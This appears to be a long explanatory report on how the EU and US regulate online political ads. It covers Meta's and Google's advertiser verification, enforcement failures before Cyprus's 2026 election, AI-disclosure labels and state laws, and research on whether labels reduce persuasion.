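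Even without a ban, the archives are temporary. Who Targets Me's *The disappearing ad library* calls Meta's seven-year limit on storing ads arbitrary, because storage costs Meta almost nothing and researchers are still studying the 2020 American election.

### The European repository and the Digital Services Act

The TTPA provides for a public EU-wide repository of online political ads, which would let people search several publishers' ads in one place. The European Commission had not set it up as of March 2026, and Liberties urged it to move quickly.

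Liberties also asked the Commission to make clear that the repository must include ads that platforms reject or remove under their own bans. Otherwise, the largest platforms could contribute almost nothing by saying that they do not sell political ads. The repository would then miss cases like those in Cyprus, where monitors found that Meta and TikTok had repeatedly sold political ads before the May 2026 election despite their bans (Carolan, 2026, *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*).

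A central repository would still depend on someone recognizing an ad as political. It would also miss influencers whom a campaign rewards directly, because the platform sells no ad then. National enforcement is another weak point. When a Hungarian media group asked the Ministry of Justice in January 2026 which authority would enforce the TTPA, the ministry replied that it had no data on the matter.

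The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives the European Commission a more direct way to act against large platforms. In April 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against Meta over suspected breaches of the act, after Bouchaud sent it his findings on political ads. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but the proceedings have no deadline.

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. One of the three breaches concerned X's ad archive, which left out important information, including the content and topic of ads and the legal entity that paid for them. Users also faced excessive delays when getting data from the archive. The other two breaches concerned X's blue checkmarks and researchers' access to public data.

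That month the Commission also accepted binding commitments from TikTok to show the full content of ads, update its library within 24 hours and improve its search tools. TikTok had up to a year to carry out some of these changes, so the faults Liberties found in early 2026 do not necessarily mean it had broken its commitments.

These two cases concern whether an archive shows what it should about the ads a platform has sold. They do not require the platform to recognize which ads are political, the task at which Meta failed most often in the audits. But outsiders can search a complete archive of all ads for political ones the platform missed, as Bouchaud and colleagues did with Meta's.

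## Checking who the advertiser is

A platform that verifies who its advertisers are can often tell that an ad is political without studying its content. If a candidate's campaign buys a video ad a week before the vote, the ad is probably political, whatever category the buyer chose. Verification can also make penalties harder to escape, because a buyer who loses an account cannot simply open another under a new name.

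Both uses matter more when campaigns can use AI. A campaign can ask a language model to reword a rejected ad until it passes review, but rewording does not change who is paying for the ad.

### What happens to a buyer who lies

Suppose a candidate for the Cypriot parliament wants to run a video ad asking for votes. Meta and Google both refuse to sell political ads in the EU, so a candidate who tells the truth cannot buy the ad from either. The companies differ in how they deal with a candidate who lies.

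Meta concentrates on the ad. Its procedure appears in Meta's *Prohibiting social issue, electoral and political ads in the EU*, a guide for advertisers:

1. If the buyer marks the ad as political, Meta blocks it in the EU.
2. If the buyer does not, Meta reviews the ad and rejects it if it looks political.
3. If the ad passes, it runs, but Meta can still take it down later.
4. Buyers who repeatedly run political ads may face restrictions, and can permanently lose the ability to advertise.

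In Cyprus, Carolan reports, Meta asked buyers whether their ads were political but did not check whether the buyers were candidates.

Google starts with the account, as Google's *Tasks required for Advertiser verification* sets out:

1. An individual may have to submit a government photo ID and a video selfie. An organization may have to submit registration documents that match the name on its payments profile.
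2. Google reviews the documents, usually within five business days. The buyer's name and location then appear with its ads.
3. Google asks whether the buyer plans to run EU political ads. If the buyer says yes, those campaigns cannot run in the EU.
4. If the buyer says no, the campaigns can run unless Google finds that they break its rules.

Google therefore also relies on what the buyer says about the ad, and EU law requires Google to ask. The difference is that Google often knows who the buyer is.

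Google does not always know who an advertiser is, because it is still rolling out verification gradually, according to its *Advertiser verification*. It intends to verify every advertiser eventually, but accounts without a deadline can run ads unverified. Google may select an account sooner if the advertiser's behaviour or ads look suspicious, and in some cases it pauses the account until the advertiser completes verification.

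Google already knew many of the political buyers because it had required identity checks for EU election ads since 2019, as Google's *An update on political advertising in the European Union* explains. When it stopped selling those ads, it moved the verified accounts into its general program. A party that had followed the old rules was therefore easier to recognize than a group that had never declared a political ad.

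On both platforms, a buyer who lies about an ad initially risks little more than the ad. Google promises at least seven days' warning before it suspends an account for breaking its political content rules. A candidate who starts lying in the last week of a campaign might lose some ads but would keep the account until after the vote. Lying about identity is riskier, because Google treats false verification details as an attempt to get around its systems and suspends the account.

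Knowing the buyer also makes it easier to decide whether an ad is political. Under the EU definition that Google adopted, an ad by or for a candidate or party is political unless its purpose is purely private or purely commercial. The platform still has to distinguish an ad for a candidate's law firm from one for the campaign, but it doesn't have to guess whether a candidate's video about hospital waiting times is meant to win votes.

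Knowing who the advertiser is helps less with ads about issues. Meta's guide treats "Fracking is ruining our community" as a banned political message but allows an ad about solar panels that lower energy bills. A solar company might run either ad, so a reviewer could not tell from the company's name whether an ad is political.

Meta told developers in *Prohibiting ads about social issues, elections or politics* (2025) that it still sells political ads and offers its verification tools outside the EU. But the authorization process that the Ohio committee went through is for political advertisers, and a committee that passes its ad off as ordinary advertising skips it unless Meta notices. The process therefore mainly checks buyers who disclose that their ads are political.

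### The Cypriot election of May 2026

Michael Sirivianos and Andreas Andreou compared how the platforms enforced their bans before Cyprus's parliamentary election on May 24, 2026. They did the work for the Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory, or MedDMO, a research hub in the same EU-funded network that studied party ads in 2024. They used machine-learning tools to search the ad libraries of Meta, Google and TikTok for ads naming the 753 candidates on the official list or their parties. The search covered ads from October 2025, when the TTPA began to apply in full. They could not get the data they needed from X.

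| Platform | Political ads found | What else the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | At least 2,457 | Meta removed under 1% while they were running |
| TikTok | 887 | The ads came from 67 advertisers and covered all 15 registered parties |
| Google | 15 | All came from one advertiser |

Many of the ads on Meta came from candidates' official accounts in the weeks before the vote. Meta could identify these buyers without checking a passport, because their names were on a public list. One candidate kept running ads after Meta had recorded 19 violations, despite the guide's warning about repeat offenders.

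The incentive to lie was therefore strong. If a candidate declared 100 political ads, Meta would have blocked all of them. If the candidate did not declare them and the overall removal rate applied, Meta would have removed fewer than one while the ads were running.

TikTok has a much older ban but made only one removal in the first 220 days after the TTPA took full effect. Its record shows that even an old ban can do little if the platform does not look for violations.

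Both companies acted much faster after the researchers contacted them through the Rapid Response System, an EU arrangement that lets outside monitors report election problems directly to platforms. Within 30 hours of a meeting with Meta, 687 takedown notices appeared. That was 172 times the previous one-day record, which was therefore about four. On TikTok, 631 removals followed within five days of a meeting. In MedDMO's *Ex-post analysis of the Rapid Response System*, the researchers concluded that direct contact with the platforms and the European Commission had brought considerably faster responses than ordinary reporting.

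The number of notices overstates how much exposure the meetings prevented, because some were placed on ads that had already finished running. But the speed of the response suggests that Meta could have acted on many of these ads earlier. The research took two people about a month each, and Meta could have searched for the same 753 names itself.

The problem also appeared outside Cyprus. University of Amsterdam researchers examined about 7,000 paid Dutch-language ads that had run on Facebook and Instagram since January 1, 2026. Parties or local candidates had placed more than 500 of them, and many stayed up for almost a week, according to Dutch News' *Meta's own ban on political advertising "is not working"*. In Hungary, Liberties found that Meta usually classified ads by their content rather than by who bought them.

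### How much credit Google's identity checks deserve

Sirivianos and Andreou wrote that Google's identity requirements "substantially constrained political-advertiser entry". The one violating advertiser they found ran its ads under "Arts & Entertainment" or "Jobs & Education". Google's count was less than 1% of Meta's, but several other differences could explain part of the gap.

Liberties points out that Google's archive omits ads that Google has stopped for breaking its rules. Some Cypriot candidates may therefore have run ads that the researchers could not see. The archive also has no keyword search, which makes anonymous advertisers harder to find there than on Meta.

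Demand may also have differed between the platforms, since a candidate for a local seat may prefer Facebook and Instagram. The counts do not show how many candidates tried to advertise on Google, or how many would have done so without verification. Researchers could check for a difference in demand by comparing what the same parties spent on each platform before the bans.

Google's policy also forbids ads that feature a party, a current elected officeholder or a candidate for national office in the EU, whoever buys them. Filters that searched for candidates' names could have stopped many of these ads, even those from unverified accounts.

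Hungary is the main counterexample, because Hunyadi and colleagues found political ads running on both Google and Meta under categories such as business and autos.

The Cypriot study is therefore strong evidence that Meta's approach failed, but weaker evidence that identity checks explain Google's low count. A better test would require verification for a random selection of new ad accounts and compare how many undeclared political ads those accounts and the other new accounts ran. Meta or Google could run that test, but outside researchers could not.

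Even if the checks worked, candidates could have moved their ads elsewhere, for example by paying Meta to show the same video, often to the same voters. The checks would then have reduced political advertising on Google by more than they reduced the total number of political ads that Cypriots saw.

### Anonymous buyers and known ones

Five anonymous operations also bought ads before the Cypriot election, running more than 450 in the final weeks, according to MedDMO's *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections*. Some worked across several platforms or used duplicate accounts. When a platform acted against one account, another sometimes took its place.

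One operation spread fake opinion polls in the last days of the campaign, although Cypriot law bans publishing polls in the final week. The platforms often acted only after the ads had reached large audiences.

An identity check is best suited to this kind of buyer. Without one, an operator who loses an account can open another. The check makes the operator use a new identity each time, and each identity may lead investigators to a real person.

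For candidates who used their own accounts, verification would have confirmed names that voters could already see, but the ads would have kept running unless Meta acted on those names. Meta could have compared its advertisers with the candidate list and reviewed every match before the ads ran. It could also have suspended the candidate with 19 violations.

If the 450 anonymous ads are all among the 3,344 counted on Meta and TikTok, they make up about 13% of the total. A check that stopped all anonymous buyers, and only them, would then have left roughly seven-eighths of the ads. But the remaining ads did not all come from official accounts, and the anonymous ads may have done more harm per ad, since at least one operation was inventing polls.

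Verified advertisers should be easier to deter because they cannot easily take on a new identity. A candidate suspended by Google would need to use someone else's account to keep advertising there. Someone might agree to this, but it would mean trouble and risk for both of them. This deterrent depends on platforms penalizing verified advertisers who break the rules.

Some buyers start under their own name and then hide it. The United States sanctioned Ilan Shor, a pro-Russian Moldovan politician, in October 2022. His official Facebook page ran ads worth €14,000 for more than a month afterwards, according to Reset Tech's *Profiting from Propaganda* (2024). A network of anonymous pages later continued the campaign. Meta could have stopped the ads on his own page by checking advertisers against sanctions lists, but to stop the others it would have had to find out who ran the network.

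Well-known operations can also get past content review. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) questions Meta's ability to detect ads from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organization under EU sanctions whose campaigns researchers already knew well.

The police can also act against known buyers, but usually too late to affect the vote. Cyprus Mail's *Police question 27 over election-day social media posts* (2026) reports that Cypriot police began questioning 27 people in September 2026 about more than 100 posts and ads that allegedly appeared while campaigning was illegal. The investigation followed 127 complaints and began four months after the election. It concerned when the material appeared, so it does not show that a candidate who mislabels an ad faces a similar risk.

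### Borrowed, rented and stolen accounts

Verification links an account to a person or organization, but it cannot guarantee that they control every ad the account runs. A campaign might borrow a supporter's account, rent one from a stranger or buy access to a stolen one. The ad would then show the account holder's real name instead of the campaign's, which would mislead anyone who relied on it.

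Google's rules make some of this harder. An agency has to identify the client whose ads it manages, and Google may pause or suspend an account that hides that it is an agency. Google may also ask an account to verify again after changes to its payments profile, billing address or business information, and it publishes the account's history of name changes. These measures would work best against someone who takes over an account and changes its details, but a friend who lends an account and keeps paying the bills would be much harder to catch.

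Generative AI could weaken identity checks if it makes fake documents and video selfies more convincing. Sending a code to an organization's own email address or phone offers some protection, because a forged certificate doesn't give the forger access to either.

The value of verification also depends on how quickly the platform closes accounts that break the rules. Suppose, using invented prices, that an operator pays $200 to rent a verified account and five cents for each person who sees an ad. If the account reaches 10,000 people before the platform closes it, the rent adds two cents per person, for a total of seven cents. If it reaches only 1,000, the rent adds 20 cents, for a total of 25. Verification alone may therefore barely raise the cost of persuasion, but it could multiply that cost if the platform also detects violations quickly.

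The pro-Russian campaign that Bouchaud and colleagues traced used more than 3,800 pages, each reaching about 10,000 accounts on average, so losing one page did little to reduce its reach. If Meta had required a separate verified identity for each page, the operators would have needed thousands of people or a large supply of stolen documents. A rule that let one verified person run hundreds of pages would have hindered them much less.

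Checks on ad accounts also do nothing about ordinary accounts that post without paying, or about callers who use AI to talk to voters.

### Who pays for verification

Paperwork can keep out legitimate groups as well as deceptive ones. Between May 1 and May 26, 2019, during the European Parliament campaign, Google received 676 applications to run political ads. According to The Malta Independent (2019), it approved 174, was still reviewing 57 and rejected 445, many of them because documents were incomplete or missing.

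The two-thirds rejection rate does not measure how many deceptive buyers Google stopped, because the rejected applicants may include some who sent the wrong form or applied again later, as well as some who were hiding something. A small group that decided to advertise in the last week of the campaign could have missed its chance because of a paperwork mistake.

Google now says a review can take up to five business days, and in rare cases 30. Because many political ads run for less than three days, a buyer who starts late may wait longer for approval than the ad would have run. Established parties are less affected because they can verify an account once and keep using it. Universal verification would be fairer if platforms completed it well before election season and helped applicants correct simple mistakes.

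Verification also costs the platform money, because it has to pay for the checks and loses revenue from advertisers who fail them or decide not to apply. Some of that revenue comes from scammers, so the platform has a financial reason to be less strict than its users would want.

A rule in one country may also push deceptive advertisers to target another. An operation that sells fake investments can translate its ads and aim them at a country with weaker checks. A group trying to influence one election is less able to switch countries, because it needs to reach the voters in that election. It is more likely to change platforms or find someone with a verified account in the country where the election is held.

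### Scam ads and the Digital Services Act

The European Commission is pressing Meta to check its advertisers more carefully, in a case about scam ads. On December 3, 2026, it preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from these ads. Millions of them had drawn billions of views in the EU, according to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

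Some of the ads used AI-generated or altered content to impersonate public figures and falsely suggest that they had profited from an investment. Clicking usually led to a fraudulent page that might ask for payment details. The Commission said Meta had failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that posted large numbers of scam ads, often automatically. It also said the risk had stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual risk assessments.

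The Commission said that verifying advertisers is one way for Meta to find out who is behind its ads. It also asked Meta to make reporting easier, train human reviewers better, and exchange warning signs with banks and other trusted organizations.

Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), which relays an Associated Press report. The company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could lead to a fine.

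The finding does not cover political ads, but stronger checks on scammers could affect political advertisers too. Like scammers, the anonymous operations in Cyprus relied on replacing accounts. A system that verifies every advertiser also does not have to decide first whether an ad is political. If a remedy covered only financial ads, Meta would again have to classify each ad before checking the buyer.

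### Sponsors from outside the EU

The TTPA bars non-EU sponsors from buying political ads in the three months before an EU election or referendum, according to Politis' *Meta to Halt Paid Political Advertising Across the EU Starting October 6*. The rule covers national, regional and local votes as well as European Parliament elections.

Article 5 of the law, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/900* (2024), sets out who may still sponsor ads about the vote. EU citizens and foreigners who live permanently in the EU and have the right to vote in that election may sponsor them. A company or other organization may do so only if it is based in the EU and no one who would fail these tests ultimately owns or controls it.

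A passport can show whether a person is an EU citizen, but who owns a company is harder to check. A company registered in Cyprus may belong to a second company, which may belong to someone outside the EU. Registration documents that match the name on a payments profile do not show the whole chain. Even a full ownership check could miss a foreign government that secretly gives an EU citizen money to buy ads.

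Since Meta and Google stopped accepting political ads in the EU, this rule has applied to few ads on the platforms where many voters see them. A foreign buyer cannot run a declared political ad on either company's EU platforms at any time of year, but can avoid the questions that apply to political sponsors by describing the ad as entertainment. Sirivianos and Andreou warn that poor compliance creates an opening for foreign influence operations. Google's general verification may still reveal the buyer's country, but only if the account has been verified and names the real buyer.

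## Labels that disclose AI use

Viewers may not realize that the people in an ad do not exist, even when the platform knows who bought the ad. An AI label gives them that information. The label does not stop the ad or change its audience, so it can reduce persuasion only by making viewers trust the ad less or by deterring campaigns from using AI.

### How anyone finds out that an ad used AI

The advertiser is the simplest source of information for a label. Meta requires the Ohio committee to disclose that its video shows invented workers and an invented factory. In November 2023, Google introduced a similar rule for election ads with synthetic content that misrepresents real or realistic-looking people or events, with exceptions for minor edits such as cropping. The Texas Tribune (2026) found YouTube's label, "Altered or synthetic content", on a video in the Texas primaries. Neither company's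 rule covers a script that a model wrote.

Platforms can also detect AI use themselves. Instagram automatically labels images made or altered with certain AI editing tools, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026). Detection is easiest when the file carries provenance data, a record of how it was made. A Colorado law requires deepfakes, realistic fakes of real people, to carry data identifying the tool and the time of creation. Some AI companies also hide a watermark in the images their tools produce. In June 2026, the governor of Texas posted a picture of what appeared to be a female version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. PolitiFact reported that Google's Gemini identified most or all of the picture as made or edited with Google AI. But a screenshot can strip out the provenance data, and many tools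 add no watermark.

When a political message doesn't disclose AI use, outsiders have to judge from the content alone. Senator John Cornyn posted a video that depicted a rival, Wesley Hunt, as a show dog, without disclosing that it was AI-made. Detection tools gave a 99% probability that it was AI-made, according to The Texas Tribune. A journalist can check one suspicious video this way, but across thousands of posts even a low error rate produces many false accusations.

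### What the state laws cover

The United States has no federal rule on AI in political ads. By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed laws that apply to it, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley. The most common requirement is a disclaimer. A few laws go further. Minnesota's bans unauthorized deepfakes of candidates made to influence an election, even if they are labeled (WashU Law's *Political Media*).

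Nearly all the disclosure laws that Gueorguieva and colleagues reviewed cover only "materially deceptive" content, which Oregon defines as content that would give a reasonable person a materially different impression from the unaltered original. Many laws are narrower and cover only fakes of candidates saying or doing things they never said or did. The factory workers in the Ohio committee's ad are not candidates, and there is no original video to compare them with, so laws like these might not cover the ad, although Meta's rule plainly does. California's AB 2355 is broader and requires political committees to disclose when they generate or substantially alter an ad with AI.

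Most of the laws apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. Courts have had few chances to decide which uses the laws cover, and some may be struck down if challenged. In October 2024 a federal court provisionally blocked California's AB 2839, which bans knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI election content.

In October 2026, Representative Shontel Brown proposed a national rule that would require simulated or altered video or audio of candidates to carry an "AI Disclaimer" statement or a standard symbol.

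### What 12,977 candidates posted

Gueorguieva and colleagues studied how much AI content campaigns produce and how often they disclose it. They collected websites, X posts and emails from candidates for offices ranging from mayor to US senator. Their list of 12,977 candidates covers elections from 2023 to 2025, though not every candidate had a website or an X account. They checked the text with Pangram, a commercial detector, and the images with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

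| Content | Samples | Flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Website text | 12,206 | 7.5% |
| Text of X posts | 15,714 | 8.2% |
| Emails | 2,076 | 3.7% |
| Website images | 464 | 10.5% |
| Images on X | 104,098 | 6.1% |

Almost nobody disclosed AI use. A search of the website text found only one statement that a site contained AI-made content. Two of the researchers then checked 505 X posts with flagged images and found no disclosure from the candidate or from X.

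The image results are less reliable than the sample size suggests. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 340 images from an earlier study, which had classified half as AI-made. The model agreed with the earlier labels on 78.3% of the images, missed AI in 16.5% and wrongly flagged 5.2%. It therefore missed about a third of the 170 AI-made images and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the 170 real ones. It must have raised false alarms less often on the campaign photos, because it flagged only 6.1% of them in total. Even so, many of the flagged images may be genuine photographs that need no label.

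The finding on disclosure would hold even if many of the images were wrongly flagged. If four out of five of the 505 flagged images were genuine, about 100 AI-made ones would still have appeared without a label. The researchers did not judge which images were deceptive, so the finding doesn't show that the candidates broke the law. They also left out video, the format of the best-known deepfake ads.

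For text, the researchers relied on independent evaluations in which the Pangram detector rarely mistook human writing for AI writing. They advise more caution about X posts, which are often too short for Pangram to work well.

To track AI use over time, the researchers scored each campaign from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (only AI content). Average scores rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for state legislatures and the US House, and between 2023 and 2024 in mayoral races. Some of the rise may come from a change in who was running. In 2024, 44 states held regular elections for 5,807 legislative seats. In 2025, only two states held them, for 180 seats, so special elections made up much more of the 2025 sample.

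Campaign finance reports did not help much to identify AI content. The researchers found 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools, mostly for outreach or logistics, and the detectors found no AI content from about half of them. Only four had paid for tools that can make images or graphics. A campaign that uses a free tool has nothing to report, and one that hires a consultant may not know the consultant used AI.

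### Whether the laws changed behaviour

Gueorguieva and colleagues also compared candidates before and after their state's law took effect, adjusting for changes in other states over the same years. Across all offices, the laws had no detectable effect on the amount of AI content. The estimated effect was −0.018 on a transformed version of the score (95% confidence interval −0.059 to 0.023).

Among candidates for federal office, the estimate was −0.035 (−0.064 to −0.005), which means modestly less AI content under a law. For state offices it was −0.026 (−0.076 to 0.024). Only the federal result is statistically significant, but the two estimates are close, so the data do not show that the laws affected federal candidates more. One significant result among several comparisons could also be due to chance. The researchers warn that these differences are not evidence that the laws changed anyone's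 behaviour.

A second analysis, which compared candidates across states, had the opposite result. AI scores were 5.7% higher under disclosure laws and 14.8% higher under prohibitions. The laws probably did not cause the higher scores. States where campaigns already use more AI may be more likely to regulate it.

None of these estimates measures whether disclosure laws achieve their purpose. A law could fully succeed without reducing AI use if campaigns labelled their AI-generated content. To test this, researchers would need to identify the content each law covers and count the labels before and after it took effect.

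### Spending on AI ads in 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, did look at video. By September 4, 2026, it had found at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI in the midterm campaigns, with just under $80 million spent on airing them (Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026)). The 69% of these ads that had no AI disclaimer accounted for 78% of the spending. Average spending was therefore about $550,000 per unlabelled ad and about $350,000 per labelled ad.

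The real share of AI ads without a disclaimer may be higher, because the project found AI ads partly by searching for disclaimers. An unlabelled ad entered the count only if reporters, an ad-tracking company or the project's own staff noticed the AI. The count also includes broadcast television ads, where Google's and Meta's labels do not apply.

Spending grew quickly after that. By October 11 the project had counted more than $137 million spent on 220 ads, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaigns. Over 70% of the 220 ads had no disclaimer (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a total of $187 million, citing the journalism institute Poynter.

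AI ads were still a small part of the midterms. In Senate races alone, the two sides spent about $463 million on ads in the two weeks to October 11, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). The spending also does not show that AI made the ads more persuasive, since a campaign may use AI simply to replace stock footage.

### Whether a label makes a message less persuasive

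In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it. Yet the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

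*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews earlier studies, which gave mixed results. In one experiment, people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI than when the same arguments were attributed to a human, especially an expert. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent, but their intention to use or share the advice did not change. Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measured, since people can rate an argument as weak because a machine wrote it and still change their minds.

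A label on an honest argument may also have little effect. Unlike a "Paid for by" line, the words "AI-generated" give viewers no hint of which side the message supports, and they do not show whether its claims are true.

A label on a deepfake gives viewers more useful information, namely that the candidate never made the recording. Gallegos and colleagues tested written policy messages, so their result may not apply to deepfakes. Viewers still have to notice the label. In an ad from the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm, a computer-generated Talarico read out social media posts the real Talarico had written years earlier. The words "AI-generated" appeared in an easy-to-miss font in the lower right-hand corner (The Express Tribune (2026)). On Meta, viewers may have to open a menu to see the label, and the company's ad library does not show whether they did. The 94.6% of participants who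 believed the label in the experiment is therefore a best case.

Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters who recognize an ad as AI-made may still absorb its misinformation. He also worries that others will stop believing anything. Where most AI ads have no label, viewers may wrongly take a missing label as a sign that a video is real.

### What disclosure costs the campaign

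People think less of a campaign that uses AI to contact them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that took a different position on that issue and wanted to talk to them about it. The description randomly named either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and gave the purpose as either informing or persuading.

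The table shows how the answers changed when the campaigner was an AI, on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Perceived positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
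| Negative view of the organization | +0.55 | +0.48 |

Openly trying to persuade raised the perceived threat to freedom by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in the United Kingdom, far more than using AI did. But using AI hurt the organization's reputation more than openly trying to persuade did. Neither made the other's effects worse, and in the United Kingdom, using AI did less harm on several measures when the campaign was already trying to persuade.

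Jungherr and Rauchfleisch argue that such reactions could limit how many people AI campaigns reach. Their results support this only for later contact, because people were just as willing to talk to the chatbot as to the human. British participants who usually avoid political conversations even reacted somewhat more favourably to the chatbot on this measure. However, participants only imagined these conversations. The experiment also did not measure whether opinions on the issue changed, so it does not conflict with the finding that labels do not reduce persuasion.

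If both results hold for real ads, a campaign that labels its AI content keeps most of the persuasive effect but loses some trust. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an experiment by Matthew Dempsey in which voters found candidates less authentic and less trustworthy after seeing an AI disclosure. This loss of trust gives candidates a reason not to disclose, but it could also discourage them from using AI if they expected to be found out.

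Gueorguieva and colleagues propose a repository that would pool platforms' existing data on AI use and be open to enforcement agencies, journalists and researchers, making hidden use easier to discover. They also want campaigns to itemize their spending on AI. The repository would be more useful for finding unlabelled ads, because spending reports would miss the use of free tools.

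## Bans on political ads and what they removed

A label leaves an ad running, while a ban is meant to stop it.

TikTok and Twitter announced bans on political ads in 2019. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, argued that people should earn an audience for their political messages instead of buying one. He warned that online ads can "influence votes to affect the lives of millions", a line quoted in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues. TikTok has kept its ban. Twitter reversed its ban in 2023, the year its new owner, Elon Musk, renamed it X. Starting in the United States, it readmitted ads about causes first, then ads from candidates and parties.

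Facebook first used its final-week block on new political ads before the US election of November 2020. When the polls closed, it paused all political ads in the country and kept most of that pause in place until March 2021.

Google and Meta stopped running political ads in the EU in response to the TTPA. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling them before the law applied, and it completed its exit on September 22, 2025. Meta announced its exit on July 25, 2025, and stopped delivering the ads on October 6, four days before the law applied in full.

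### What counts as a political ad

The TTPA's definition, which Hunyadi and colleagues reproduce, covers preparing, placing, promoting, publishing or delivering a message by any means. Normally someone pays for this, does it in-house or does it as part of a political ad campaign. The message is political advertising if it meets either of two tests:

- It comes from a political actor, or someone sends it on that actor's behalf, unless it is purely private or purely commercial.
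- It is "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour, or a legislative or regulatory process, at any level from a town council to the EU.

An environmental group's ad asking people to support a clean-air bill meets the second test, although it names no party or candidate. The words "liable and designed" set two conditions, so a film trailer that happens to change votes is not a political ad unless someone designed it to.

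The law exempts official information about how to vote and the free space that some countries give candidates in public places or the media. It also exempts public information from governments, unless it is both likely and designed to influence a vote or a law. This last exemption is hard to apply when a government campaigns through its own information ads, as Hungary's did.

Meta's ban also covers what it calls social issue ads. Charities and campaign groups therefore lost their ads along with the parties.

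Google and Meta still had to classify ads after leaving the market because, as Hunyadi and colleagues point out, a company that refuses political ads has to decide which ads are political. Refusing them spares the company the law's duties on labels, consent and record-keeping, but only for the ads it manages to keep out.

### Why Meta left

Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) blames operational difficulties and legal uncertainty for the decision. Meta objects in particular to the limits on targeting and delivery, which it says would make ads less relevant. It says it faced an "impossible choice" between ending these ads in the EU and rebuilding its ad service into one that would not work for advertisers or users, with no guarantee that regulators would accept the result.

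Ingo Dachwitz, who writes for the German digital-policy site netzpolitik.org, suspects that Meta's ban on political ads deliberately continues a strategy proposed inside the company in 2014. His commentary *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* (Dachwitz, 2026) cites a book by Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook employee, who says that the Facebook executive Joel Kaplan proposed protecting the company from regulation by getting politicians to depend on its ads. Dachwitz points to the panic the ban caused among German campaigners who had come to rely on the ads.

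This is an inference about motive, and a story about 2014 is weak evidence of why a decision was made in 2025. It also does not explain why Google left first.

AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025), an opinion piece by a researcher who has tracked political ads for five years, calls the exit a failure of responsibility and says the platforms will barely lose revenue. The revenue claim fits both explanations, because a company that earns little from political ads has little reason to rebuild its ad system for them and loses little by withdrawing them to pressure lawmakers.

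If pressure was the aim, it has not yet changed the EU's Political Advertising Regulation. In November 2026, EU Commissioner Michael McGrath hosted a meeting to review early experience with the regulation. The European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) lists legal clarity and easier compliance among the meeting's goals.

### How much disappeared

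The bans closed a large market in Hungary. During the first nine months of 2025, Hungarian political advertisers spent about €10.6 million on Google and Meta. Government agencies, Fidesz politicians, and media and groups allied with them paid 87% of it. Spending was eight times as high as in the Czech Republic, even though only the Czechs held an election that year.

By December 2025, most of the major political advertisers in Hungary had no active ads on either platform, or ran ads that were far less political. Hunyadi and colleagues call this the one clear effect of the bans, but they did not quantify the decline.

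The number of ads may also have fallen further than the number of people they reached. The most popular AI-made video that got past Meta's filter had 28 million views, in a country of fewer than 10 million people.

Political ads came closest to disappearing completely in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) reports that every party's digital ad spending and reach were effectively zero before the September 2026 state election. A few hundred ads that mentioned the main parties still ran in the preceding months, but they reached few people and very few came from official campaigns.

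Before the federal election of February 2025, German political advertisers spent around €14 million in three months. Saxony-Anhalt has about one-fortieth of Germany's population, so its proportionate share would have been only about €350,000.

The ban was much less effective elsewhere, including in Cyprus. Politicians' ads were still running in Ireland in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026), and Meta rejected them once alerted to them. Meta ran the same ban in all of these countries, so the difference between Cyprus and Saxony-Anhalt may be due more to how many candidates were willing to break the rule than to how well Meta enforced it, though no study has tested this.

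Campaigns that stop advertising on two platforms can also spend that money elsewhere. AlgoSoc followed 65 campaigns that reported their own advertising during the Dutch election of October 2025. Only 43 said which media they had used. The three largest that did not say had spent more than €3.2 million in total, including €2.4 million by the liberal party D66, the election's biggest spender.

### Six weeks without political ads

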